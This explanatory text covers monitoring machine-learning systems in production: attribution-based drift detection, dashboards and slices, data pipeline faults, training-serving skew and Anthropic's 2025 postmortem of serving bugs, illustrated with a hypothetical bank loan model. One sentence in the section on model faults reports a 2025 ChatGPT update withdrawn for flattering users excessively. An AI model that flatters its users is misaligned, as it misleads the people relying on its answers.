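The researchers tried this with a model that predicted how long surgical patients would spend in the operating room, which a hospital could use to plan its schedule. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if it were in live use.

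Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13, as a faulty pipeline job might. The chart of the model's overall error showed no sign of the swap. The chart for the room 6 feature clearly showed that the feature went from lowering the error to raising it at that point.

The fault didn't show in the overall error because the two rooms handled only a small share of the procedures. If they handled 2%, for example, and the error for those procedures rose by half, the overall error would rise by 1%. Lundberg and colleagues add that monitoring the inputs would also miss the swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often, because each code would appear as often as before.

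The charts also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The feature for general anaesthesia briefly raised the error soon after the simulated launch. The researchers checked the records system and found a broken link between two forms, which had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some patients at one hospital.

The other problem was a real change in medical practice. One feature marked patients having ablation, a procedure for atrial fibrillation. At first it lowered the model's error, but over the three years it became less useful and eventually increased the error. The hospital had started using a faster technique that freezes tissue, improved its older equipment and hired specialised staff, so the procedures took less time than they had in the training data.

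These two discoveries are stronger evidence than the swapped rooms, because the researchers didn't know about the problems beforehand and confirmed the causes with the hospital. Still, this was a test on stored data, and Lundberg and colleagues show charts for only a few of the 2,185 features. They don't report how many other charts had suspicious jumps that weren't caused by a fault. They also knew to look at room 6, whereas an engineer on duty would need an automatic way to choose among thousands of charts.

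Explaining the error also requires labels. The hospital has them as soon as an operation ends, but the bank gets them a year late. It never gets them for the people it refused, so this method would not reveal the false zeros. The bank could use it to find faults in the records of people it approved, such as swapped codes for two branches, but only long after the faults began.

### Explanation shift

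Mougan and colleagues work without labels. They define explanation shift as the distance between a model's attributions on familiar data and its attributions on new data. To detect it at the bank, an engineer would follow these steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for past applications that the model didn't see in training.
2. Compute them for this week's applications.
3. Train a second, simple model to guess from the SHAP values alone whether an application is old or new.
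4. Measure how well it guesses, using the probability that it ranks a random new application above a random old one. A result near 0.5 means it can't tell them apart, so the loan model is using its inputs as before.
5. If the result is clearly above 0.5, look at the second model's coefficients to see which features gave the new applications away.

The main advantage over ordinary drift detection is that changes with no effect on the predictions don't cause alerts. If the bank records each applicant's phone type but the model doesn't use it, its SHAP value stays at zero however much the mix of phones changes. This holds for the kind of example Mougan and colleagues analyse, where the unused feature is independent of the others.

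Attributions can also change when the average prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, a model adds two numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the ranges are swapped, the sums look the same, but each feature's contribution is different. Something similar would happen at the bank if new applicants had higher debts and higher incomes, and the effects on the predictions cancelled out.

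In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues changed only the relationship between two features. They drew 50,000 cases in which the features were unrelated and 50,000 in which they had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was roughly the product of the two features. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature separately found no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but the same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

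This shows that attributions can reveal changes invisible in any single feature. But an ordinary monitor of the predictions would probably have caught this one too, because the average product of the features rises from 0 to 0.2. The benefit also depends on the type of model. In the linear model above, income's SHAP value is income on a different scale, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives the same result for both.

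Mougan and colleagues conclude that explanation shift can be a better indicator of changed model behaviour than shifts in the inputs or predictions. They don't claim that it can reveal a loss of accuracy, and they cite proofs that no method can do this in general without labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same detector, also to find out whether a model's behaviour has changed and which features are involved.

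### Faults that only attributions would catch

The next table compares three monitors for the bank's linear model. The first tracks each input separately, the second the average prediction, and the third the average attribution of each feature.

| Change | Inputs | Average prediction | Average attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False zeros for 10% of applicants | More zeros | Rises from 8% to 9.2% | Income rises by 1.2 points |
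| Higher debts, offset by higher incomes | Both change | No change | Debt rises, income falls |
| Change in a feature the model doesn't use | That feature changes | No change | No change |
| A job gives some applicants each other's incomes | No change | No change | No change |
| Recession makes the same applicants riskier | No change | No change | No change |

Attributions show which changes in the inputs affect the model's predictions and by how much, but they don't catch any fault here that both of the other monitors miss. If the model hasn't changed, they depend only on the inputs, so they add no information about the world and can't reveal a recession that leaves the applications looking the same.

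A model that combines features in more complicated ways might give a different result for the mixed-up incomes, because a low income could matter more for someone with high debt. One can also construct changes that only attributions reveal, for example if two pairs of features exchange their relationships and the predictions stay the same overall. Neither the experiments by Mougan and colleagues nor those at the hospital show how often real faults look like this.

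Naveed and colleagues list changes in attribution among the properties that teams can monitor in the inference layer, but attributions seem more useful for investigating an alert than for raising one. If 300 of 2,000 features have drifted and predictions have risen by a point, the attributions may show that three features account for nearly all of the rise.

### Unstable attributions

Random sampling is at least one clear cause of the doubts about stability that Hong and colleagues heard from practitioners. Many methods try only a random sample of the possible orders or combinations of features, so two runs can give different results for the same applicant.

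Random errors matter less for monitoring than for explaining one refusal. If each SHAP value is off by 2 points at random, the average over 10,000 applications is typically off by only 0.02 points. For models made of decision trees, which are common in lending, the algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues avoids sampling, so it gives the same answer every time.

Calculating attributions exactly doesn't prevent false alarms when the model changes. Suppose the bank retrains its model, and the new version is just as accurate but relies more on employment length and less on income. The attributions will jump on the day of the switch although nothing is wrong. The engineer should compute a new baseline for each version of the model and mark the switch on the chart.

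### Correlated features

Older applicants tend to have longer careers, which makes it harder to divide the credit between age and employment length. The SHAP formula needs an average prediction when only some features are known, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest:

- The software can use values typical of people who share the known features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but a feature can get credit that belongs to another. If the data contained an exact copy of income that the model never used, income's 12 points would be split into 6 for the real feature and 6 for the copy.
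- The software can fill in values from the baseline group regardless of what is known. An unused copy then gets nothing, but the calculation may include impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model has never seen anyone like that, so its predictions for them may be meaningless.

The bank should choose one method and keep it, since switching methods would look like drift. It can also add up the SHAP values of closely related features and track the total. For example, the total for age and employment length is less sensitive to how the software divides credit between the two, but the engineer has to work out which one changed.

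### Computing cost

Calculating SHAP values directly soon becomes impractical as features are added, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each one. Four features have 16 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Lundberg and colleagues estimated how long a general sampling method would take to give precise results for a kidney disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 hospital visits. It would have needed almost two days of processor time to calculate ordinary SHAP values, and more than three years to calculate values for every pair of features. Their method for tree-based models was thousands of times faster.

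A team can also choose to explain only a sample of its predictions. If income's contribution typically varies by about 6 points between applicants, the average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect the 1.2-point shift in the zero-income week. Sampling works less well for small slices or for faults that affect only a few people.

### What an attribution says about the applicant

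SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, and the model may be wrong about the world. A large contribution from income doesn't prove that a higher income would make someone repay. An engineer who wants to know why the predictions changed needs this description of the model, but other people may mistake it for a fact about the applicant. Hong and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misuse interpretability tools and trust the results too much.

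The explanation for one of the 600 people whom the bank wrongly refuses each week would list income as the main reason, at +12 points. This accurately describes what the model did, and a loan officer would probably find it convincing, since an applicant with no income is a poor risk. She would discover the mistake only by comparing the recorded income with the payslip in the applicant's file.

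## Charts and dashboards for people who judge the model

A loan officer who reads one explanation at a time won't notice that hundreds of applicants have the same problem. She needs a display of many applicants at once. Teams usually put such displays on a dashboard, a page of charts that updates as new data arrive. An alert fires only under conditions somebody set in advance, but a person who knows lending may notice something in a chart that nobody anticipated. A participant told Leest and colleagues that analysts at one financial technology company are "constantly eyeballing the time-series" of the system's decisions.

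### A fault hidden in the average

Suppose the bank's debt job used to get each applicant's debts from a credit bureau, but a new version reads them from the bank's own accounts. For established customers, the job now misses loans from other lenders, so their debts look a little smaller. New customers have no account at the bank, so the job fills in €50,000 for each of them.

| Group | Applications a week | Approved before | Approved after |
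|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 9,000 | 5,580 (62%) | 5,760 (64%) |
| New customers | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 240 (24%) |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) |

The overall approval rate doesn't change, because 180 extra approvals among established customers offset the 180 lost among new customers. All five of the bank's checks pass. Incomes are correct, the model is sound and approvals are in the middle of the 55–65% range. A drift detector on debt would probably raise an alert, since a tenth of applicants suddenly have the same debt, but the alert wouldn't show that the bank is turning away new customers.

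An analyst could work this out from five views, each of which answers a different question.

| View | Question | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate over time, with the expected range and marked events | Is this week unusual, and did anything happen at the same time? | A flat line at 60% |
| Approval rate for each slice | Who is affected? | New customers fall by 18 points |
| Individual applications | What do the affected people have in common? | Every new customer owes €50,000 |
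| Distribution of debt against last month's | Which values have become more common? | A spike at €50,000 |
| Old model against new model | Did a new version of the model cause this? | Both versions refuse the same people |

She might have no rule about debts of €50,000, but she would know at once that 1,000 strangers can't all owe the same amount.

### Slices in practice

In four of the seven focus groups, teams tracked their measures separately for subgroups. Three of these teams used business categories such as country, device type or how long someone had been a customer. The fourth defined its subgroups by feature values, for example users with more than 20 sessions a week. The reason, according to Leest and colleagues, is that many changes are local. A national holiday, for example, may affect sales in only one country.

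The bank would need to split the data by a business category to find this pattern. Whether someone is a new customer isn't one of the model's four features, so an engineer who splits only by the model's inputs could miss the pattern. The credit department would probably think of this split first, because it already reports on new customers separately.

The overall approval rate can change just because the sizes of the slices change. If new customers rose from 10% to 20% of applicants and each group's approval rate stayed the same, the overall rate could fall from 60% to 58% with no fault in the model. The chart should therefore show the number of people in each slice as well as the rate.

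Rates in small slices also vary more by chance. With 1,000 new customers a week and a true approval rate of 42%, chance moves the weekly rate by more than 3 points only about one week in 20, so a fall of 18 points is obvious. In a slice of 50 people, chance moves the rate by more than about 14 points that often, so the same fall would barely stand out. Watching many slices also produces false alarms, just as testing many features does.

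Choosing slices of the data is harder than calculating results for them. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found much less work on detecting or investigating faults in subgroups than on setting thresholds and building dashboards.

### Marking events on a timeline

A line chart is more useful if it shows the range the analyst expects and the dates of events such as advertising campaigns, holidays and new model versions. One participant told Leest and colleagues that the "tricky thing" about the measures on such charts is that "they naturally go up or down". Analysts often knew which outside event had caused a change, but some teams had no way to record it.

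The missing record can also affect training. The same participant's team often had temporary events in its training data. The retrained model adapted to them, and its performance dropped once they ended. If someone had marked the weeks of these events on a chart, an engineer could at least consider leaving them out.

But marked events can suggest false causes. If the bank marks 50 events a year, nearly every dip will have one beside it. The analyst should ask whether the event would affect the people whose results changed. For example, a campaign aimed at students can't explain a fall in results among applicants over 60.

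### Comparing an old model with a new one

Before the bank replaces its model, it can run both versions on the same week of applications and compare their decisions.

| | New model approves | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model approves** | 5,700 | 300 |
| **Old model refuses** | 300 | 3,700 |

Both models approve 60%, but their decisions differ for 600 people, with each model approving 300 whom the other rejects. The analyst can read a sample from each group of 300 and judge which model made the more sensible decisions. She can do this before the labels arrive, although her judgement doesn't replace them.

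Uber's Manifold was an early visual tool for comparing models. It groups cases by the size of the models' errors and shows which features differ between the groups. The bank could use this approach only on past loans, because measuring errors requires labels.

Comparisons can go wrong if the models haven't scored the same cases. The security company Sophos ran into this when comparing its own malware detectors with other companies' products, because some had scanned only part of the files. *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes a dashboard with a slider that sets what share of the detectors must have scanned a file for it to count. Setting it to 100% makes the comparison fair but may leave very few files, while 0% includes every file, so a detector may look good only because it skipped the difficult ones. A red border marks any detector that scanned too few files for its results to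 be reliable.

### Two faults at Sophos

Sophos uses the dashboard to monitor models that detect malicious files, web addresses and emails. The first tab shows detection rates and false alarms, and its users range from data scientists to senior management. The second tab, mainly for engineers, shows how much data is coming in and what share of it is missing labels or file types. Data scientists use the third tab, which breaks the results down by file type and malware family. Users can click on a chart to open the underlying cases.

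In one investigation, data scientists saw the red border and a sudden drop in performance for the Microsoft Office model. The second tab showed a spike in incoming files, most of them Excel, and the third showed that most missed detections were Excel files too. When they excluded Excel files, performance looked normal. The cause was a surge of malformed Excel files that the model had failed to scan.

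The other fault involved the model that checks PDF files, which had a low detection rate for one malware family. A data scientist opened some of the files and found that they were compressed archives with PDFs inside. The model had been analysing the archives themselves as if they were PDFs. The team then fixed the software that prepares the files. An overall detection rate could easily have hidden this problem, and recognising it took someone who knew what a PDF file should look like.

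Filtering out the Excel files helped to locate the problem, but the model was still missing malicious ones. Anyone can make a bad average look better by filtering out the group that causes it, so a chart should always show what it leaves out. The Sophos dashboard always shows its main filters, but the file-type filter is in a section that is closed by default.

Sopan and Berlin noticed that senior users rarely used the filters and looked only at the charts on the first page. If the first page of the dashboard showed only the overall approval rate, the bank's managers would miss the fall in approvals among new customers. Users at Sophos also couldn't tell whether an empty chart meant a broken system or a search with no results, until the developers added clearer messages.

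The people who built the dashboard reported these cases. The cases show that staff can use it to find real faults, but not how many faults staff missed, how often a chart misled them, or how long the same work would have taken without the dashboard.

### What practitioners ask for

For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (2022), Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi interviewed 13 practitioners who were building or needed monitoring tools in fields such as finance, health care and online retail. The researchers asked what an ideal monitoring system would look like and what information it should give its users.

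Interviewees wanted software to find the slices in which a model behaves unexpectedly, so that nobody has to guess which ones to check. They also wanted to customise the charts, and one asked for overlays that combine different time scales, business measures and model measures. At the bank, such a chart could show the approval rate for new customers above the number of new accounts the bank opens each week. Another interviewee thought monitoring could help a lot in comparing their company's "champion" model, which was in use, with a "contender" that might replace it.

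They also wanted the results to lead to action. Some asked whether people without technical training would understand a chart and whether it would help anyone improve the business. They preferred suggestions to automatic retraining because they wanted people to make the decision. They worried about overload, and one said they would be angry if they were woken at midnight for drift that turned out not to exist.

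Customisation and simplicity can conflict, since every extra overlay is one more thing to read. The Sophos dashboard therefore shows a few fixed charts first and puts the detailed ones on later tabs. The bank could do the same, with approval rates for new and established customers on the first page and everything else on later tabs.

All 13 interviewees worked in machine learning operations, with an average of 2.7 years' experience, so the interviews are a better guide to what engineers want than to what credit analysts want. Two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler, which sells monitoring software. People can also ask for features that turn out not to help them.

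### Do displays help people find faults?

Naveed and colleagues found two user studies for their 2026 review, one of TAMAS, which is for systems of AI agents, and one of Panoptes, a small programming language for writing monitoring rules. *A Domain-Specific Language for Monitoring ML Model Performance* (Kourouklidis, Kolovos and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Panoptes with ten data scientists at British Telecom.

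The participants spent about an hour reading the documentation and then answered 15 questions about an example. Next, they used a simulated call centre where a model predicted whether customers were satisfied. They ran it under normal conditions, then with a change in the inputs, which the existing rule detected. Finally, the researchers gave them settings that changed how the inputs related to satisfaction and asked them to write a rule to detect that change. Most participants completed every part of that task. The participants also rated how much effort Panoptes could save, and gave the highest scores to the parts that ran automatically.

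The simulation's dashboard only displayed the results. The researchers supplied the settings that caused each change, so nobody had to find a fault by looking at a chart. The study is evidence that data scientists can learn the language quickly, but it doesn't show whether displays help people find problems. Other studies may have tested this directly. The review covers only monitoring in production, so it would leave out visual tools that researchers tried only in a laboratory.

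Research on explanations gives some reason for caution. Kaur and colleagues (2020) reported overtrust, and Shergadwala and colleagues cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that models meant to be easy to interpret could make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes, possibly because of information overload. Both findings are about understanding a model, so they may not apply to a chart of approval rates. Still, a manager who sees the approval rate stay at 60% every week could easily conclude that everything is fine.

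### Testing a dashboard with its users

The bank could find out whether its dashboard works by testing it on 20 credit analysts who had no part in designing it. An engineer prepares 12 weeks of stored data and plants a different fault in each of six weeks. Some of the faults affect only one slice. Each analyst judges six weeks with the dashboard and six with the department's existing weekly report, and each set contains three faulty weeks. The engineer swaps the two sets for half the analysts, so that an easy week doesn't favour either method.

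For each week, the analysts state whether something is wrong, who is affected, how sure they are and what they would do next. The results might look like this:

| | Dashboard | Weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty weeks recognised | 42 of 60 (70%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Normal weeks wrongly called faulty | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

The dashboard's advantage is less clear when faults are rare. If one week in 20 is faulty, an analyst using the dashboard for 100 weeks would catch 3.5 of the five faults and raise 28.5 false alarms. With the report, she would catch two and raise 9.5. Catching 1.5 more faults is worth 19 more false alarms if each takes an hour to dismiss, but perhaps not if each stops lending for a day.

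If the analysts are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, they may be trusting the charts too much without learning from them. The engineer could add a week in which the dashboard has stopped updating and still shows the previous week's data. If most analysts call that week normal, the page needs to show the date of its latest data prominently.

People in a test know that something may be wrong, so they look harder than they would in their daily work. After the launch, the bank should also count how often analysts open the dashboard, and ask those who have stopped using it why they stopped.

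## Faults that begin outside the model

A fault in a data table, a server or a lending rule can look like a bad model on a chart of predictions. An analyst who sees a bad week on a dashboard will naturally suspect the model, since it produced the scores, but still has to find out where the problem began.

### Why other faults look like model faults

As the zero-income week shows, the bank's model returns a plausible score for any well-formed input. If the four numbers it receives don't describe the person accurately, the model can work correctly and still give that person the wrong score.

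In *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, her notes for a Stanford course, Huyen (2022) writes that internal errors cause a large share of what looks like drift on monitoring dashboards. Her examples include missing values that a job fills in wrongly, the wrong version of a model, and a bug in an app that forces users to change their behaviour. If the bank's application form stopped accepting decimals, applicants would start typing round numbers. A drift detector would then correctly flag a change in the entries, even though the applicants themselves had not changed.

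Faults also spread from one part of a system to another. A team in the study by Leest and colleagues found part of its data missing because one table drew on another that hadn't refreshed. Two of the seven groups had models that fed other models. If the bank also used its income table to set credit card limits, one faulty job would make two models look bad in the same week.

### Nine sources of trouble

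| Where it starts | Example at the bank | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or late source data | The credit bureau's file arrives after the debt job has run, and the job writes zero debt | More approvals |
| Changed unit or schema | Another team starts storing debts in cents | Far more refusals |
| Wrong join or filter | A job matches people by surname and birth date, so some get a stranger's debts | A few absurd decisions |
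| Training-serving skew | The training data contain income after tax, the live data income before tax | Too many approvals from the first day |
| Stale feature table | The employment table stopped updating in March, so people who lost their jobs still seem employed | More defaults a year later |
| Serving software or hardware | One of ten servers still runs last year's model | Two scores for the same application |
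| Decision rule | Someone types a cut-off of 1% for 10% | Few approvals, normal scores |
| Feedback from the model's own actions | The bank trains the next model on decisions that the last one produced | Old mistakes that survive retraining |
| Real change in the world | A large local employer closes | More defaults among ordinary-looking borrowers |

An employer's closure belongs in the table because it can produce the same chart as a software fault.

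Sculley and colleagues gave an early warning about such links in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that dependencies on data can be harder to manage than dependencies on code, partly because engineers have fewer tools for finding them. A programmer who changes shared code can usually look up which programs use it, but the team that switches debts to cents may not know that a loan model reads that column.

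### Training-serving skew

A bank often computes the same feature twice, once from old records to train the model and once for each new applicant. If different people wrote the code for each, the results may differ. Huyen describes the typical outcome as a model that does very well in development and poorly once deployed.

Timing is a common source of faults. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a feature that counts clicks so far. If the training job reads the count later than the live system did, the two get different numbers for the same item.

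The bank could miscalculate employment length in the same way. The live job subtracts the date the applicant started work from the date of the application, while the training job subtracts it from today's date. If the training applications are two years old, everyone in the training data appears to have worked two years longer than they had when they applied.

Suppose 10% of applicants with one year of employment default, but only 7% of those with three years do. The training job records the one-year group as having three years, so the model learns that three years means a 10% risk. A new applicant with three years then gets a score of 10% instead of 7%, and the bank refuses her because it approves only scores below 10%.

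A chart that compares this week with last week would stay flat, because the fault has been there since launch. To find it, an engineer can run old applications through the training job and compare the results with the model inputs that the bank stored at the time. The applications have to be old, because the two jobs give the same answer for anyone who applies today. A simpler safeguard is to save the four numbers that the live model receives and train the next model on those.

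The ACM Queue column also describes skew in the mix of cases, which can happen when a bug in the sampling code selects the wrong records for training. Each value may be correct, but the model learns from an unrepresentative group. If the bank's sampling code left out everyone who applied by phone, the model's predictions for phone applicants would be based only on data about other applicants.

### Decision rules and feedback

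A better model can lead to worse decisions if nobody updates the rule that turns its output into actions. Two of the groups that Leest and colleagues studied monitored actions partly to catch thresholds that had not been updated after the model improved.

Suppose the bank will lend to anyone whose true risk is below 12%, but its old model underestimates risk by two percentage points. The credit department allows for this by setting the cut-off at 10%. The data scientists then release a new model without the error, and nobody tells the credit department. An applicant with a true risk of 11% used to score 9% and get a loan. She now scores 11%, which is correct, and the bank refuses her.

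Feedback is harder to see because it can take months to build up. In an example from the same ACM Queue column, a system scores 100 videos and shows a user the top ten. The other 90 get no clicks because the user never saw them. If the next model is trained to treat the missing clicks as a lack of interest, it will rank those videos low as well. Huyen illustrates the same process with two songs that start out almost equal. The one ranked slightly higher gets more clicks, which raises it further.

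Something similar could happen at the bank if it counted refused applicants as likely defaulters when it trained the next model. In the zero-income week, 600 people would enter the training data as defaulters with no income, although most would have repaid. Even if an engineer repaired the income job the following Monday, the false records would remain, and the next model would be trained on them.

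### How common these faults are

Six groups told Leest and colleagues that damaged or missing data was a main cause of failure. Three of them described empty feature tables, two described tables that had stopped updating, and two described tables with wrong values. These numbers show that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens, because a group that had one empty table in five years counts the same as a group that had one every month.

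These faults can go unnoticed for months. An engineer at an online retailer said that the team had joined and filtered some tables, and noticed only "after a few months" that one filter had removed a quarter of the data. The harm from such a mistake depends on which quarter is missing. The bank's model would probably be only slightly less accurate if a random quarter of past loans were missing from its data, but if every loan to a self-employed person were missing, it would have almost no information about such borrowers.

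*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with some of Google's largest machine learning pipelines and examines the outages of one of the oldest. It classifies each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning and by whether it had to do with the system being distributed, meaning that many computers share the work. Most of the outages were not mainly about machine learning.

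Huyen reports the count as 96 failures, of which 60, or about 63%, had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many of these came from the distributed system, such as job scheduling errors. Others came from the data pipeline, such as incorrect joins between data from several sources.

In her talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, summarises the same study differently. She classes 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". Her 30% is about 29 of the 96 outages, whereas Huyen's figures leave 36 that were related to machine learning. The difference may come from the wording, since a fault can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

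McGlohon's percentages imply that between 30 and 60% of all outages fell outside both of her categories. The figure is a range because an outage could belong to both. The remaining outages came from ordinary faults, and she lists badly tested releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems as typical causes.

These shares may not apply to a bank, and 63% may be too high for a company like this one. Google's pipeline ran on a huge number of machines, while the bank could score 10,000 applications a week on one, so it would have fewer scheduling failures and perhaps relatively more trouble with source data. The Google study also covers only outages that somebody noticed and investigated, so it may miss problems that are harder to notice than a failed job, such as a model that is slightly unfair to one group for three years.

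### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models. The bugs affected versions of Sonnet, Opus and Haiku.

| Bug | Models affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
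| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September |
| A wrong setting produced nonsensical words and characters | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, until 2 September for Sonnet |
| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus |

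The routing bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug misrouted 16% of requests.

The share of people affected was larger than these figures suggest. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even if each message had only a 1% chance of error, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30). In practice, errors were less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before. Some users therefore got several bad answers in a row while others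 had no trouble.

The second bug was easier to recognise. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious errors.

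The remaining bug had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes lost the most probable token on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. They added a workaround.
2. They later found that parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so the token that ranked highest in one part might not do so in another.
3. In August 2025, they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, believing that they no longer needed it.
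4. The workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Without it, the method sometimes gave completely wrong results.

This error appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. It could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same question might get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

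### Why the tests missed the bugs

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Its engineers also try the model and release changes to a small group of users first. These tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake within an answer. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on evaluations whose results vary a lot by chance.

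Such a bug can easily go undetected. For example, suppose a model normally gets 80% of the questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, and a faulty server spoils half of the answers that would have been correct. If 0.8% of the questions go to faulty servers, the score falls by about 0.3 points. Nobody would notice, because chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 16% of the questions go to faulty servers, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is hard to miss, but only if the test questions are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch errors like the routing one.

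Users noticed the problem first, but their complaints in early August looked like the usual criticism. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. They jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine server change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Anthropic isn't unusual in learning about a fault from users. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents come to light first in public.

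Anthropic wrote the postmortem itself, and outsiders can't check its percentages. The company also claims that it never lowers quality because of high demand, which a list of bugs can't prove. But it gives specific dates and models and admits several mistakes by staff, which makes its explanation of the bugs more believable.

Even the number of known issues changed as the company learned more. Willison's blog post of 9 September, *Anthropic status* (2025), quotes a status page with two resolved issues and mentions an earlier report of 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the models affected. The postmortem lists three issues, one more than the status page showed on 9 September.

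### When the model is at fault

Sometimes a model gives bad answers even though nothing is wrong with its inputs, servers or rules. Two of the groups in Leest and colleagues' study searched records such as training scripts for faults that arose in training but only became visible in live use. A well-known case is the 2025 update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

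Models can also fail on rare cases. Huyen calls these edge cases and distinguishes them from outliers, which are unusual data that a model may still handle well. A pedestrian on a motorway is an outlier, but becomes an edge case only if a self-driving car handles it badly. At the bank, a 90-year-old applicant with correct records would be an outlier. If the model gave every 90-year-old a default risk of 80%, the fault would be in the model, and changing the data pipeline would not fix it.

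In other cases, it is harder to tell where the fault began. An executive told Huyen about a company that had bought a model to predict how many groceries to order. It worked well at first, but within a year it consistently overestimated the amount needed of some items and underestimated others. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until they had to give up on the model. One could attribute the failure to the model being out of date, to shoppers changing their habits, or to the company having nobody to maintain the model.

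### Who classifies the fault

The same fault can count as a machine learning problem in one study and as a software problem in another. Huyen lists problems with data collection and processing among the failures specific to machine learning, but in her summary of the Google study she lists wrongly joined data among the causes not directly related to machine learning. Moving every data fault from one category to the other could reverse the study's main result, even though the outages would be the same.

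People's jobs probably also affect how they classify a fault. At the bank, a machine learning engineer might record the false zeros as a data fault, while a data engineer might say that the model should never have accepted an employed applicant with no income. P4's reused parameters could likewise count as a configuration mistake or a badly built model. The bank could avoid some of these arguments by recording separately where each fault started and what people had to change to fix it.

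It should also record how much harm each fault did. For example, a lender might have eight data pipeline faults and two model faults in a year. If each pipeline fault lasts one day and causes 120 wrong loan refusals, the eight cause 960 in total. If each model fault causes only 20 wrong refusals a day but goes unnoticed for 130 working days, the two cause 5,200. Although 80% of the faults began outside the model, the model faults caused 84% of the wrong refusals.

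## Tracing an alert to its cause

A fault can begin anywhere between a source table and a decision rule, so an engineer who receives an alert needs a way to narrow the search. Suppose the bank's approval rate falls from 60% to 47% in one week. The weekend before, the bank had released a newly trained model and a new version of the job that computes employment length. Either release could have caused the drop, and so could a change in who applied.

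### From alert to repair

The engineer can start with the checks that take the least effort. Each check depends on records that someone chose to keep before anything went wrong.

1. **Confirm the alert.** The engineer recounts the approvals from individual decisions, because the job that calculates the rate may be faulty. This requires the decisions themselves and not just the weekly percentage.
2. **Measure the effect on decisions.** A fall of 13 points means 1,300 fewer approvals a week, or 260 every working day. That is enough to stop automatic refusals while the search goes on. The bank must have kept each applicant's score and decision, and the version of the rule that produced it.
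3. **Compare slices.** Approvals have fallen in every region and age group, which suggests a fault inside the bank. If only new customers were affected, the engineer would start with the tables that treat them differently. The bank needs to store each applicant's groups, including those the model doesn't use.
4. **List what changed.** The list should cover code, configuration, table schemas, model versions and outside events such as a holiday or a factory closure. Someone must have kept a dated log of all of these.
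5. **Follow the data upstream.** Starting from the decisions, the engineer inspects each earlier stage until the data look normal. The fault probably lies just after that point. This takes a lineage graph, plus row counts and summary statistics for every stage from ordinary weeks.
6. **Replay stored inputs.** The engineer scores the week's applications again with the suspect parts switched back to their old versions. The bank must have kept the raw records as they stood when each person applied, since today's tables may contain later corrections. It also needs working copies of the old jobs, model and rule.
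7. **Fix the fault and its consequences.** Repairing the job helps future applicants only. To find the people it has already harmed, the bank needs a record of which job version processed each application.
8. **Watch the result.** The approval rate should return to the level that the replay predicted, so the engineer has to save that prediction.

### Lineage graphs

In a lineage graph, every table and job is a node, and arrows run from inputs to outputs. For employment length, the path might run from payroll records through the employment job to a feature table, then to the model and the decision rule.

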